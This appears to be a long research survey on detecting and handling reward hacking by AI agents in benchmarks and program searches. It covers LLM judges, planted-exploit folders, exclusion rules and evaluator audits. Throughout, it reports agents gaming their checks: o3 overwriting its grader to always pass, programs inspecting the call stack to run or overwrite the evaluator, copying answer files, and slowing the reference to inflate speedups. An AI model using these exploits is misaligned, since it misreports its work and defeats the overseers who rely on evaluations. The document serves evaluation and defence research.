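GPT-5 did worse on the nine ambiguous problems, with two misses and two false alarms. Both misses involved a wrong test case. The judge didn't see the tests, so it classified programs written to match the wrong answers as honest mistakes. Over all the problems, its false-alarm rate was 1% and its miss rate was 16.7%. Gabor and colleagues note that METR reported the same miss rate on its own tasks but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, perhaps because those tasks were more complicated.

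The definition of gaming affected the results more than any of these errors did. GPT-5 marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as gamed, or 25.3% if heuristics count as gaming.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compares judges given only the task and the agent's final report with judges also given the full log of the agent's actions. It counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, which is useful because a failed program can look a lot like a gamed one, as the four honest programs in EvilGenie did.

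### GSO's HackDetector

In the GSO benchmark, models try to speed up real software projects. A model solves a task if its patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025), who work on GSO, found that tests alone let too many gamed patches through, so they added an LLM judge called HackDetector.

For each patch, HackDetector assembles a file with the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short set of rules for telling improvement from gaming. GPT-5 then judges the file several times independently, and the detector takes the majority verdict. It also reports the majority's share of the votes as its confidence.

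One patch it helped to expose was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to speed up the selection of rows from a dataset. If the requested row numbers are consecutive, the software can copy the rows as one block, which is about 100 times as fast as fetching them one at a time. The expert's patch checked every number, but Claude's checked only the first, middle and last, so a request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 returned rows 0 to 4. The tests were unlikely to catch this error because they used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers, and random numbers almost never pass Claude's check by accident.

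HackDetector flagged an average of 30% of attempts across the models tested. Gamed patches that still passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts. The speed requirement removed most of these, leaving 1% to 5%.

Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of patches it flagged by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. Checking flagged patches can reveal false alarms but not gamed patches that the detector missed.

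Voting also improves accuracy less than it would if the judges made independent mistakes. In that case, three judges that are each right 90% of the time would reach a correct majority 97% of the time. But three readings of the same file by the same model under the same rules are far from independent. A confidence of 100% means that GPT-5 gave the same answer each time, and that answer could still be wrong.

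### Planted exploits

With planted exploits, evaluators don't need a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced them in text-based games, and Efroni and two co-authors then added them to the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal Bench 2.1.

The researchers put a folder called `admin` in the agent's workspace, containing the task's reference solution, the tests used for grading, and a note describing the contents. The operating system recorded each time a program opened one of these files, and a script read the record after the agent finished. The researchers ran five agents on every task with five versions of the instructions, for 2,225 runs in all.

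GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs with no warning, in 15.9% with a general instruction to avoid unintended solutions, and in none when told not to open solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the general instruction (59.8%) than with no warning (47.7%). It still opened them in 16.3% of runs when the instructions named the folder and forbade reading it.

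The record reliably shows that an agent opened a file, but deciding whether that was gaming still takes some judgement. A routine text search through the whole workspace would also open the files. Claude Opus 5 read the tests on one task that carried no warning, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The paper describes the note as telling agents to stay out of the folder, but the note's printed text only explains what the files are for. Flags from runs with an explicit ban are therefore easier to interpret.

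The method also detects only exploits that the researchers planted. It counts an agent that games the task in another way as honest, so the measured rates are lower bounds. Unplanned exploits are common in this kind of benchmark. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports exploits confirmed by an LLM judge in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, the slightly older version. One task in another benchmark could be beaten with a fake software package, a fake process or a fake program.

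Opening a file marked "solution" takes far less skill than building a convincing fake, so there is no strong reason to expect the same models to do both. Efroni compared four of the models on two other gaming benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 gamed most often with the planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task. All four models gamed at least 78% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, and none gamed more than 2% on EvilGenie. Planted exploits seem to be a good measure of how readily a model takes one particular shortcut, but not of how often it games overall.

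They can also be used to test other detectors. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for agents that report the right value without having done the work. To test it, the researchers inserted correct answers into runs that the detector had already cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs where nothing the agent did could have produced the value, and 2 of 45 where the agent's code had written it. This gives an estimated miss rate of about 5%, at least for gaming this simple, which checking only flagged cases could not provide.

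### Twenty gamed programs in a thousand

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) tested five language models as auditors of other models' transcripts. The transcripts came from a collection in which human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour. When METR (2025) released the collection, its best monitor for reward hacking had a 0.96 probability of rating a random gamed transcript as more suspicious than a random honest one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

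An auditor that rates transcripts needs a threshold above which it flags them. Hall and Thompson found that the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking when the threshold was set to flag 5% of honest transcripts. GPT-5 caught 98%, according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study.

Some of these cases were easy to detect. Every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always gave a pass. In its reasoning, o3 had explained that the official scorer would accept the result. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

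A catch rate of 98% with 5% false alarms sounds excellent, but most programs in a typical search are honest. Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs and 20 are gamed. The auditor flags

$$20 \times 0.98 \approx 20 \text{ gamed programs} \quad\text{and}\quad 980 \times 0.05 = 49 \text{ honest ones.}$$

Only 29% of its flags are correct. In general, if a share $p$ of programs are gamed, the auditor catches a share $r$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the honest ones, then the share of flags that are correct is

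$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

The result depends heavily on $p$ and $f$. These figures keep the catch rate at 98%:

| Programs checked | Gamed | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 19.6 | 49 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1% | 19.6 | 9.8 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5% | 2.9 | 49.9 | 6% |
| The top 10 | 2 | 5% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 83% |

The last row uses the earlier example, in which gamed programs are concentrated near the top of the ranking. An auditor's flags are much more likely to be correct there, even though the auditor is no more accurate.

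OpenTools also gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct detections. The same error rates would produce that ratio if about 3% of transcripts were gamed.

Reviewing only the 69 flagged programs still saves a human reviewer most of the work of reading all 1,000. At ten minutes each, the reading time falls from about 167 hours to 11.5. False alarms do more harm if the evaluator discards every flagged program automatically, because the best honest program then has a 5% chance of being discarded. That chance is higher if the judge flags unusual programs more often.

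A second auditor with the same error rates and independent mistakes would reduce the flagged programs to about 19 gamed ones and 2 or 3 honest ones. But two language models may well be fooled by the same things, so it is better to pair a model with a different kind of check. For example, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) first searches submissions for suspicious patterns, such as download commands and copied code. It then gives the findings and the task's rules against copying to Claude Sonnet 5, which makes the final decision.

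Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors are not yet suitable where people need to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that known error rates can be subtracted out. If the auditor flags a share $q$ of all programs, then

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 6.86%, which gives the correct 2%. When gaming is rare, though, the estimate is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the auditor's true false-alarm rate on these programs were 4% instead of 5%, the same flags would mean that 3% of them were gamed.

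An auditor that reads each transcript separately can also miss failures that are visible only across several traces, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. In a program search, for example, each child might add one special case that looks like an ordinary bug fix, but someone who compared twenty generations would see a growing table of memorised answers.

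### Searches that learn to satisfy the judge

All these error rates were measured on programs or transcripts that already existed when the judge read them. During a search, the judge's verdicts help determine what the search produces next, as the verdicts of Vesper's reviewing agent did.

Suppose a judge misses 2% of gamed programs and a search produces 200 gamed variants. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one variant goes undetected is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or 98%. Its descendants can then inherit whatever made it look legitimate.

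*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this happening over months of automated searches at work. The searches evolved prompts rather than programs. One model rewrote the instructions for an agent that did jobs such as reviewing contracts, and the system kept the highest-scoring versions.

In one search, an LLM judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The search exploited this by adding an instruction for the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more accurate at finding problems in the contracts.

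In the same paper, an agent passed all 47 contract cases by copying the expected answers from old result files it found in its workspace. In a clean sandbox, without those files or any tools, the same agent passed 32 of 47 (68.1%). Some of the drop may come from the missing tools, because prompts written for agents with tools could make them loop when the tools were gone. The judge correctly scored the copied answers as matches. Isolation would have prevented this exploit, but not the keyword trick.

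The leak was discovered by accident. In one of the 47 cases, the answer key wrongly listed a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so a perfect score meant that something had gone wrong. Wahi now plants such impossible cases on purpose and calls them canaries. A canary takes almost no effort to add and works however the answers leaked. But it has only an even chance of catching an agent that copies answers for a random half of the cases.

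Wahi spent four rounds rewriting the instructions for a judge that rated code quality, but its exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. This is weak evidence for putting reasons first, because the judge matched only three more reference ratings than the original across 54 sets of code, and a language model had produced 39 of the reference ratings. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, also uses a prompt that puts the reasoning before the probability of gaming.

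Wahi therefore blocks any change that fails a mechanical check, even if the judge approves it. In about fifty rounds of search, these checks and the later re-tests stopped or reversed 13 changes, three of which would have told the agent to read files or run commands. The drawback is that a mechanical check can't be overruled when it is wrong, as with the legitimate program that only tried to count processor cores.

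Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* likewise advises AlphaEvolve users to compute scores in the evaluator's own code rather than with a language model. That isn't possible for something like the quality of an explanation. Held-out cases offer little protection there, since the same biased judge scores them. A separate measurement, the agent's accuracy at finding problems, exposed the keyword trick because the wording of the agent's explanations couldn't affect it.

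## Exclusion rules and how they change the reported result

Once a reviewer or detector has judged a solution to be gamed, evaluators have to decide how to treat it. Two reasonable exclusion rules can give very different results for the same runs, and can even change which of two systems ranks higher.

### Five ways to handle a gamed solution

| Action | Effect on the search | Effect on the published number |
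|---|---|---|
| Give it the lowest possible score | It rarely becomes a parent | It can't win, and it counts as a failure in any average |
| Bar it from becoming a parent | It can't pass its code on to children | None, unless the evaluator also removes its score |
| Replace it with the best valid solution | None, if this happens at the end | The best score falls to that of the best valid program |
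| Drop the run | None | The run disappears from both the successes and the total |
| Remove the leaderboard entry | None | The submission loses its honest results too |

Researchers often use zero as the lowest score, but this penalizes gamed programs only if honest programs score above zero. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, ran searches on the Can't Be Late scheduling problem and used the negative of the cost in dollars as the score. The best programs averaged about −92, so a gamed program with a score of zero would have beaten them.

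Replacing a gamed winner suits program search better than dropping the run, because the same search may also contain hundreds of valid programs. Replacement works best with several independent runs to choose from. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that trains a model to predict flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and language model 52 times each, and 302 of the 312 runs followed the rules about data. They calculated that someone who made three attempts and discarded any that broke the rules would have at least a 99.88% chance of keeping a valid program. If half of all runs broke the rules, the chance would be 87.5%.

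### Ten tasks and three percentages

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and passes six, and reviewers find that it gamed two of those six. There are three ways to report its success rate:

| Convention | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every pass | 6/10 | 60% | How often does the evaluator accept the agent's work? |
| Count gamed passes as failures | 4/10 | 40% | How often does the agent deliver a legitimate solution? |
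| Drop the gamed runs | 4/8 | 50% | How often does the agent succeed when it doesn't game the task? |

The 40% figure is most useful to someone who plans to use the agent under similar conditions, since they can't use gamed work. But it may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the two gamed tasks without gaming them.

Dropping the gamed runs gives the same result as assuming that the agent would have solved one of those two tasks, in line with its success rate on the other eight. The resulting score is too high if agents tend to game the tasks they find hardest, and too low if they look up answers they don't need, as Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have done in Cursor's tests. Evaluators can check whether the agent can solve the two tasks by closing the exploit and running them again. If the other eight results stay the same, the new score will be between 40% and 60%.

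The range can be far wider in practice. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement.

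The choice of convention can also reverse a comparison between models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited passing runs at the company Scale AI. On 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed, the newer Fable 5.1 passed only 36, so it looks worse. But the audit found deliberate gaming in 36 of Fable 5's passes and 4 of Fable 5.1's. If those passes count as failures, Fable 5 solved 13 tasks and Fable 5.1 solved 32. The comparison is rough, because the two models may not have had the same access to the projects' stored history.

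The same data show a problem with reporting gaming as a share of passes. When a model stops copying answers, it fails some of the tasks it used to pass, and those tasks drop out of the calculation. The gaming rate fell from 73% for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%, so the dropped tasks explain only about 7 points of the fall.

Luo and colleagues suggest publishing the "integrity gap", the share of passes that the agent didn't earn, beside the score. In the ten-task example, this is two out of six, or 33%. Their definition also covers passes without any evidence of deliberate gaming. In one case, the evaluator accepted tests that an agent wrote in a new file, although the task required an existing one. Evaluators therefore have to state whether an exclusion rule removes honest mistakes like this or only deliberate exploits.

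### The CloudCast score cap

In CloudCast, a task from Cheng and colleagues' study, the aim is to send data to several cloud regions as cheaply as possible. Sakarvadia and colleagues used it to compare 12 simple search agents with one another and with three established ones, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The score was

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{cost in dollars}}.$$

Reading some of the winning programs revealed that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had written ones that used the evaluator as an oracle. A Python program can inspect its call stack, the list of functions that are waiting for it to finish. Because the evaluator had called these programs, the evaluator's functions were on that list. One program looked for functions with "sim", "eval" or "runner" in their names and tried to run them itself. This would let it score many possible solutions and return the best, without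 having a method for planning routes from the information provided.

The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, while the gamed ones typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded every program above that threshold.

This rule needs only one comparison per program, and nobody has to read any code, but it would also reject a real breakthrough. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a cost of \$99 and a score of 0.015 to about \$66, so the rule would exclude any honest program that cut the best genuine cost by more than a third. A cap based on a proven limit, such as a cap of 3 in circle packing, wouldn't exclude honest programs. CloudCast has such a limit too. Every destination has to receive all the data, so the cost can't be lower than the price of sending it to each destination over the cheapest link that leads there.

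The cap also keeps gamed programs that score below 0.015. These could have won some of the searches, but the published averages suggest they rarely did. The best scores of the 12 simple search agents averaged 0.0098, with a confidence interval of ±0.0002. A single winning score of 0.014 would have made that interval about four times as wide.

The researchers applied the cap after the search, so it couldn't stop gamed programs from becoming parents, though a code check during the search could have. Google Cloud's list of forbidden operations includes `inspect` and `sys`, the modules Python programs usually use to examine their call stack. A scan for them would probably have caught these programs regardless of score. The cap could still be useful for flagging programs that someone should read before accepting or rejecting them.

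### DeltaML-Bench's layers

Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026), in *DeltaML-Bench*, gave agents 48 published machine-learning projects and asked them to improve on the published results. Their safeguards have four layers:

1. A program scans the code for hardcoded results, numbers that match the reported score, and words such as "dummy" and "fake". Any violation earns a score of zero.
2. Another check looks for evidence of real training, such as a saved model above a minimum size and logs in which the error falls. A missing model invalidates the submission, while missing logs only lead to a review.
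3. An optional LLM judge reads the code. If it flags a submission with a confidence above 0.7, the submission is invalid.
4. A language model reads the record of the whole run and gives it a pass or a fail.

Legitimate work could break some of these rules. For example, "dummy variable" is a standard term in statistics, and a small model may take up less space than the minimum. The 0.7 threshold would mean more if someone had checked how often the judge is right at that confidence level. Moukpe and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't estimate how often their safeguards miss gaming or raise false alarms.

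They ran the models in two agent programs, an existing one called Modular and their own, ARG, which explores a tree of possible solutions. The safeguards flagged none of the ARG runs. If all 576 planned runs took place, the false-alarm rate for ARG is probably below about 0.5%. It could be higher for Modular, whose runs may leave different files and logs. The result doesn't show how often the safeguards miss gaming.

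The treatment of flagged runs decides which agent program looks better for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the six-hour runs, it succeeded in 47 of 192 attempts with Modular and in 58 of 192 with ARG. The safeguards flagged 64 of the Modular runs. If none of those 64 are among the 47 successes, the two conventions give these rates:

| Agent program | Flagged runs count as failures | Flagged runs dropped |
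|---|---|---|
| Modular | 24.5% | 36.7% |
| ARG | 30.2% | 30.2% |

The published comparison favours the researchers' own program and matches the column that counts flagged runs as failures. Counting them this way is common and sensible for measuring how often each program delivers a real improvement. But a reader who saw only the other column would reach the opposite conclusion.

### Kevin's zero-reward rule

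An exclusion rule matters even more when the scores also train the model. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write GPU kernels for KernelBench tasks. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch.

In early experiments with a smaller model, many answers copied the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. Others wrapped a kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch if the kernel failed. Such an answer is correct and about as fast as PyTorch, so it scores about 1.3.

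The training method made this worse. In the simplest version, it compared 16 answers to the same task and reinforced each one according to how many standard deviations its score was above the average. If 15 answers fail and one copies PyTorch, the copy's score is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, standard deviations above the average. Any positive score gives the same result, so even a slow copy would be reinforced just as strongly.

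If the copy also scores zero, all 16 answers have the same score and the model learns nothing from the task. A zero-reward rule can therefore stop a model from learning to cheat. But the model learns to write kernels only if some answers succeed without cheating, so Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable starting model, QwQ-32B.

On tasks that combine several operations, the stronger model took a subtler shortcut by writing kernels for the easy operations and leaving the slow ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. In response, the researchers gave zero to any answer that contained a PyTorch functional operator. The rule is easy to enforce, but it also rejects a program with an excellent kernel for the hard part that uses PyTorch for something trivial.

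After training, Kevin's share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and its average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 38% and 0.78. Only Kevin was trained under these rules, so some of the gap may reflect experience with the rules rather than skill at writing kernels.

### Competition rules and appeals

Some benchmarks have exclusion rules set in advance. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. The agents had to train a model to make the predictions and could not fill in the answers themselves or look at other people's solutions.

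A plagiarism detector compared each agent's code with the 50 leading public solutions to the same competition. It ignored the names of variables and functions, which a copier could easily change, and measured how many short sequences of code the two programs shared. Similarity above 60% led to disqualification and further review. None of the medal-winning programs the researchers plotted exceeded this threshold.

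A language model also searched the medal-winning runs for rule violations. It flagged 14.1% of the runs by OpenAI's o1-preview for writing predictions by hand, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm. Automatically disqualifying the flagged runs would have lowered o1-preview's medal rate from 16.9% to about 14.5%.

Competitions may also let entrants appeal before they are excluded. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) asked teams to train agents to do tasks in Minecraft. Under its rules, the organisers would read the top entries' training code, run it again and check that the new agents behaved like the submitted ones. If they found a problem, the team could appeal, and the organisers would remove the entry if the appeal failed. The retrained agents were used only to catch cheating, and the submitted agents' scores still decided the winner,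 so an honest team couldn't lose its place because retraining went slightly worse.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes the case of OB-1, an agent from a company called OpenBlock. OpenBlock first entered OB-1 with modified time limits, then said it hadn't known the change was against the rules and resubmitted the agent. OB-1 also turned out to have encrypted solutions stored inside its program file. Terminal-Bench removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. Terminal-Bench automatically checks for incorrect settings but says it also relies on the community to find cheating after the fact.

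Judges can disagree about whether an agent broke a written rule. *ProgramBench* (2026) had agents recreate existing programs without seeing the source code. It first allowed internet access and penalised an agent if at least five of nine LLM judges found a violation, such as downloading the original code. The judges often disagreed about agents that read the code of other software packages already stored on the machine. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rebuilt a program called handlr after reading the code of its dependencies, but not of handlr itself. *ProgramBench* eventually blocked internet access instead.

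### Rules written after the results

Sakarvadia and colleagues chose their cap after they had seen the scores, and PERFOPT-Bench added rules after its first round. Setting rules this late gives authors some control over the outcome, even if they act in good faith. They may look harder for gaming in a rival's results than in their own, or stop adding rules once the numbers look right.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how much the choice of rule could matter in their flight-delay study. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent's final program broke a data rule. Five trained on the labels of the evaluation set, and five used information from the whole batch of flights to predict each one. The score is the chance that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw:

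| Runs excluded | Best score | Median result of keeping the best of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8293 | 0.7499 |
| Those that trained on evaluation labels | 0.8036 | 0.7493 |
| Those that used the whole batch | 0.8293 | 0.7498 |
| Both | 0.7695 | 0.7493 |

The seven highest scores all came from runs that broke a rule. The starting program scored 0.7148, so excluding both groups removes more than half of the best run's apparent gain, but it hardly changes the result of a typical set of three attempts. Rule-breaking runs are especially likely to distort the reported results of program searches, which usually include only the best program.

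The simplest protection is to set the rules before the runs, as this study did by including its data rules in the task instructions. Nobody can list every exploit beforehand, but researchers can decide in advance who will review the winners, what standard they will apply and how a gamed solution will count. If they need a new rule later, they can apply it to every system and repeat the affected runs, as PERFOPT-Bench did.

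Authors can also publish the results both with and without the exclusions, which lets readers see how much the exclusions matter, as a single headline figure would not. In METR's report, the time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts cheating, while the typical results in the flight-delay study barely depend on the exclusions.

Finally, authors can release the excluded solutions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published every final program and explained their verdict on each suspicious one. In one borderline case, an agent had used the evaluation flights, but not their labels, to weight the training examples. They allowed it, and report that excluding it would have changed the relevant comparison by only 0.0001. They also published the results of a simpler rule they decided not to use, which flags a run when it scores more than 0.03 higher on the evaluation set than on the unseen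 flights. This rule would have excluded two valid runs and missed two that had trained on evaluation labels.

Outsiders need the accepted solutions as well, because those may include gaming that the authors missed, as the kernels that Sakana AI published did.

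## Auditing the specification before and between runs

Rejecting a program that games the benchmark does not close the gap it exploited, so a later search can find the same gap. In a specification audit, the auditor looks for such gaps by working out which bad programs the evaluator would accept, including those no search has produced yet.

### The audit procedure

An audit has six steps:

1. List what the true objective requires, including anything that seems too obvious to write down.
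2. Mark which of these requirements the evaluator checks.
3. Submit trivial solutions, such as an empty output or a constant, and solutions that break one requirement each on purpose.
4. Run solutions that people already trust, to see whether the evaluator accepts them and scores them sensibly.
5. Repair the evaluator.
6. Repeat, because a repair can leave other gaps open or start rejecting honest work.

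In Cheng and colleagues' load-balancing task, the first three steps could have produced this table:

| Requirement | Did the first evaluator check it? | Deliberately wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert's work gets done | No | Runs only the busiest expert |
| Processors share the work evenly | Yes | Puts all the work on one processor |
| The program decides quickly | Yes | Pauses before it answers |

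All three programs should score badly. The first would have received a perfect balance score, exposing the gap before the search found it.

Auditors can also generate wrong solutions mechanically. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in 780 ways, for instance by scaling numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows. The evaluators for 35 tasks rejected every clearly wrong output. Four other evaluators accepted outputs with errors well beyond the stated precision. The remaining one gave full marks to tables with "not a number" in place of the answers, because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value. Language models told to attack these tasks had found none of the five gaps.

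An auditor trying to exploit a benchmark should face the same conditions as a real entrant. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor that scans a benchmark for flaws and builds a working exploit. It must start the benchmark the official way and can use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. According to Luo and colleagues, BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. A working exploit is stronger evidence than a warning from a reviewer such as AlphaEvolve's critique agent, because anyone can run the exploit and see the score.

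### Hacker, fixer and solver

In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues published an automated audit that uses three language-model agents. Each round has three stages:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass a task's tests without doing the task. In most rounds it can read the evaluator's code.
2. The fixer edits the evaluator to reject the hacker's exploit.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

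The loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds of attack.

Access to the code helps the hacker find exploits it would otherwise miss. KernelBench scores a kernel by its speedup over PyTorch, so a program can raise its score by slowing PyTorch down. On one task, a hacker found the PyTorch reference in memory and made it do useless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The evaluator reported a 93,862-fold speedup. In 49 attempts without access to the code, no attacker used this exploit.

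The loop ran on a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then attacked the repaired evaluators with stronger models that couldn't read the code. On KernelBench, the attacks' success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 39% to 17%. When the researchers gave Gemini published exploits to copy, its rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench and from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench.

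The results differ partly because the KernelBench tasks share one evaluator, so a repair made for one task protects the others. The researchers tested the repaired evaluator on square matrix multiplication, using repairs from 13 other tasks and none from that task's own fixer. Terminal Bench tasks have their own tests, so far fewer repairs carry over. Some of these tasks can't be repaired at all. For example, one requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

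The 0% success rate on KernelBench is limited evidence too. An attack counted as successful only if it reached a speedup of at least 12, so an exploit that produced a false speedup of 3 would have counted as a failure, even though it could easily have won a program search. With no successes in 49 attempts per model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The attackers also got no feedback from the evaluator, whereas a search agent gets a score for each candidate and can build on a partial success.

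### Repairs that reject honest work

To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver. This solution never called `load_inline`, PyTorch's standard command for adding custom GPU code, so it still passed when the fixers blocked that command along with the exploits. The final evaluator stopped every attack, but it also rejected every honest kernel from both test models.

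The researchers then showed a fixer an honest kernel that had failed, and the fixer relaxed two of the checks. The 0% attack rates come from this corrected evaluator, which accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, about the same as before the audit.

Terminal Bench had a real solver throughout, yet the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On one task, the agent had to debug a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The test stopped programs that faked success but also rejected honest ones that used regularization, a standard guard against overfitting.

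*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, checks each repair in three ways: a language model reviews the change, the evaluator must accept a stored set of honest solutions, and a solver attempts the task from scratch. One repaired evaluator accepted all 11 stored solutions but excluded a file that a new honest solution needed, a mistake exposed by the attempt from scratch. Claude Opus 5's honest attempts passed 93% of the time before the repairs, 91% after repairs made with these checks, and 71% after repairs made without them.

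The follow-up also runs the tests in a separate sandbox. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, isolation alone cut Opus 5's attack success from 69.9% to 30.1%, and the repairs cut it to 12.1%. But when Opus 5 could read the evaluator's code, it still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, and in 81.1% on KernelBench. These figures support Google Cloud's advice to hide the scoring code from the model.

One task in the follow-up, which involved a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why an audit needs several rounds:

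1. At first, a submission could replace the tests with its own. The fixer accepted only the file that needed repair and added protected tests.
2. The hacker replaced the function that compared results with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function.
3. The hacker found that function through the call stack and overwrote it. The fixer moved the comparison into the tests themselves.
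4. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, and each led to another repair.

For comparison, the researchers collected a batch of attacks on the original evaluator and repaired it once. The repaired version still used the comparison function from step 2. Opus 5 beat it in all three attempts but failed in all three attempts against the evaluator from the repeated audit.

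### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In each SWE-bench Verified task, an agent must fix a real software bug. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove tasks with unsuitable tests, leaving 500 tasks. The remaining tests check that the bug is gone and, where possible, that everything else still works, but a wrong patch can still pass them.

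Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write such patches for 49 of the tasks. The first version of the study reported that the model succeeded on 14, or 28.6%. That version also reported that 134 public submissions to the benchmark had pass rates 14.1 percentage points higher on those 14 tasks than on other tasks of similar difficulty.

Rajan revised both findings after running each passing patch and the developers' fix on the same inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only "exploits" that passed were the correct fix. The other 11 tasks, or 22.4%, accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. One such patch checked the call stack and changed its behaviour inside two test functions.

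Even the corrected rate depends on the attacker as well as the benchmark. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 57.8% of the same tasks, and in 32.0% when the prompt left out part of the correct fix. The tasks were also the first in the dataset, not a random sample, and came from only 2 of its 12 software projects.

The 14.1-point gap is weak evidence that exploits inflate scores. It appeared in 123 of the 134 submissions, but they all attempted the same 49 tasks, so nearly every submission would do better on the flagged tasks if those happened to be easy. Rajan repeatedly flagged random tasks of matching difficulty and got a gap at least as large 8% of the time. Without the three false alarms, the gap fell to 7.6 points, and random flags produced a gap at least that large 25% of the time.

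The 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 exploited in its first run had a gap of 28.6 points, and randomly flagged tasks almost never had a gap that large. But that run produced a passing patch, honest or not, on only 32 tasks, and flagging all 32 gave a gap of 27.1 points. Tasks that are easy to pass by cheating tend to be easy to pass honestly too. When Rajan pooled three runs and compared the exploitable tasks with others that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, a modest difference remained ($p = 0.014$). Weak tests therefore probably raise pass rates, but by much less than the raw gap.

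If all 14.1 points on 14 of the 49 tasks were inflation, the average score over all 49 would be about 4 points too high. Researchers also have to test the submitted patches to find out whether any were wrong, because the comparison can't show that.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated plausible but wrong patches and used them to write stricter tests for about half of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. Many of the rejected patches may have been honest attempts that missed a case.

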